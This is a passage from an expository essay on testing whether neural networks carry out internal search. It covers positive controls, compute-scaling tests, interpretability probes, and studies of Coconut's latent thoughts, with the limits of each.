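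**The test detects search in a positive control.** A *positive control* is a system known to have the property in question, which here would be a network of the same architecture that the tester has trained to search and has confirmed does so by examining its internals. The tester needs more than one control because training runs differ. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) found that some looped networks could add numbers much longer than those in training, while others trained in the same way failed at lengths just beyond those in training.

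The number of controls limits how high a detection rate a tester can claim. If the test detects search in all of n independent controls, the lowest detection rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is 0.05^(1/n). Five successes out of five are compatible with a rate of only 55%. It takes 29 straight successes to establish a rate of at least 90%, and 299 to establish at least 99%.

Even then, the controls might be easier to detect than a search that arose without anyone training for it. Brewer discusses a similar weakness in the argument about plate tectonics. The geologist Robert Stern argues that rocks survived from before and after a certain period, so the lack of rocks from the period itself indicates that plate tectonics had stopped. But something peculiar to that period may have destroyed its rocks.

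### Where the test is most reliable

Looped networks trained with a random number of steps come closest to meeting these conditions. They include the maze networks of Bansal and colleagues and the looped language model of Geiping and colleagues. Sokoban agents meet the conditions only in part because nobody forced them to wait during training, though they got some practice by pacing. Ordinary language models with filler tokens are worse candidates because testers can't assume the models learned to use the fillers in training. An outside tester of a commercial model usually can't inspect its training or build a control with the same architecture.

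The test is most reliable for a looped network trained with anywhere from one to 32 loops, with the number chosen independently of the problem, and rewarded for the best answer it could give at every number of loops. If the network solved long problems by a search that advanced with each loop, it should do worse after one loop than after 32, because the search would not yet have reached the solution. Suppose its curve is flat over the whole range, it still fails many long problems, the measurement excludes gains above one point, and all 29 controls improved. Search spread across the loops would then be an unlikely explanation, and a tester could reasonably lower its probability from 50% to about 10%.

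This estimate applies to search that uses the loops. A shorter search could finish within the first loop. Geiping and colleagues' model runs eight layers even with a single loop, and Ma and Sojoudi's construction shows that some eight-layer transformer can look ahead 33 edges in a graph. A search might also use every loop but rank its candidates so badly that the answers never improve.

### Evidence from inside the network

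Probes and interventions can reveal a process that a compute test misses. They found plans in DRC(1,9), and Cheng and Zhang traced a search circuit in a network whose accuracy stayed stable when they changed the number of steps. Kaplan reports a similar mismatch between behavior and activations in work unrelated to search. A language model fine-tuned on a rising share of harmful medical advice kept giving normal answers until the share reached about 90%, although readings of its activations had already been shifting. When Kaplan switched off the model's written reasoning, its answers shifted too.

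Failing to find a plan inside a network is also only an absence of evidence, and how much it counts depends on how often the method would find a plan that was there. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a method that failed this check. The method tested whether a direction in a language model's activations belonged to a set of directions associated with moral judgments. At one position, directions known to belong scored between 0.40 and 0.47, while random directions could score as high as 0.56. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that a low score at that position "cannot certify absence of anything".

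Positive controls can fail too. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports that the same kind of control was detected 79% and 100% of the time at two layers of one model, but 55% and 7% of the time at two layers of a larger one. In the larger model, the manipulation meant to create a detectable effect often had the opposite effect, so the low rates partly reflect a faulty control.

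A successful explanation of a network's behavior doesn't rule out search either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that researchers may identify one process that contributes to a behavior and miss others. If they found a pattern detector that helps choose a chess move, another part of the network may still compare moves.

### Search-like patterns that do no work

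Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a model is searching when it isn't. Much of the recent debate concerns *Coconut*, a method that trains a language model to feed its final activations back in as its next input, called a *latent thought*, instead of writing out its reasoning. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) proves that a latent thought can represent every node reachable within a given number of steps, much like the list in the nine-node graph search. The Coconut paper had reported such a pattern in trained models and interpreted it as breadth-first search.

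Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested this interpretation with control models in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. One control followed the same sequence of training stages but replaced the latent thoughts with fixed, learned tokens, so it fed nothing back. Like Coconut, it concentrated probability on the nodes that lead to the answer. A version of Coconut that kept the feedback but mixed up the training stages showed the reverse pattern. The training stages therefore seem to affect the pattern more than the feedback that was supposed to carry out the search.

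They also removed the latent thoughts, which amounts to a compute test with six steps and none. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach did the same in a separate study, *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026). These are some of the results from the two papers:

| Model and task | Accuracy with thoughts | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| Aswal and colleagues: Coconut, graph problems | 98.0% | 97.8% |
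| Aswal and colleagues: control without feedback, graph problems | 95.4% | 95.6% |
| Aswal and colleagues: Coconut, arithmetic | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues: pretrained GPT-2 with Coconut training, graph problems | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues: two wide layers trained from scratch, graph problems | 96.0% | 30.9% |
| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues: twelve narrow layers trained from scratch, graph problems | 72.4% | 70.0% |

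On graph problems, the latent thoughts of the pretrained models were almost unnecessary. A backup process might take over when they are missing, so Aswal and colleagues also tested the thoughts without removing them. They ran the model on a different problem and inserted only the thoughts from the original one. This did almost nothing to recover the original answer, while inserting the activations for the text of the original problem recovered much of it. The thoughts still had some effect, since greatly amplifying certain directions in them changed more answers than amplifying random directions did. Aswal and colleagues caution that even such a causal effect doesn't prove that a particular mechanism is at work.

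Rizvi-Martel and colleagues read the latent thoughts step by step. In the pretrained models, the final answer dominated from the beginning, which suggests that the model solved the problem in its first pass and then copied the answer forward. In the two-layer models trained from scratch, the thoughts put most weight on the correct next node and some on the alternatives, and removing the thoughts cut accuracy in one run from 94.5% to 13.8%. The last two rows of the table compare networks of about the same size, trained in the same way, that differ only in shape. The returns to latent thoughts are steep in one and nearly flat in the other.

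For the pretrained models, the flat returns and the internal evidence both indicate that the search does not take place in the latent thoughts, but they don't rule out a search elsewhere in the model. The model still answers about 98% of the graph problems in a single pass, and GPT-2's 12 layers would be enough for a search of five or six rounds. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues call this single-pass solution a shortcut, but acknowledge that they did not investigate whether the model had learned to do the reasoning steps internally.

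### What a proof of absence would need

To prove that a network doesn't search, a researcher would have to show that no part of it searches on any relevant input. Finding another algorithm that explains its behavior would not be enough. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. For a network that computed whether exactly one of its two inputs was 1, they tested two different algorithms, and both matched the network perfectly, even when the researchers intervened on its activations. If an algorithm without search passes such a test in a larger network, a search algorithm might pass it too.

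The answer also depends on how freely a researcher may translate activations into the steps of an algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the translation can be arbitrarily complex, any network matches any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. In one experiment, they obtained a perfect match with language models whose weights were random. By that standard every network searches, so no one could prove that a network doesn't. Restricting the translation to linear functions avoids this problem, but researchers could then miss a search that the network encodes in a more complicated way.

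The definition of search can determine whether a network counts as searching before anyone examines it. If search requires a hundred evaluations, each starting only after the last has finished, then Leela can't search in one pass, because its 15 layers can't perform that many sequential steps. But that definition also excludes the six-layer network that compares two routes through the nine-node graph. If scoring several moves by their predicted results and picking the best is enough, then the chess program by Ruoss and colleagues searches, because it predicts the chance of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest, even if its network never represents a later position.
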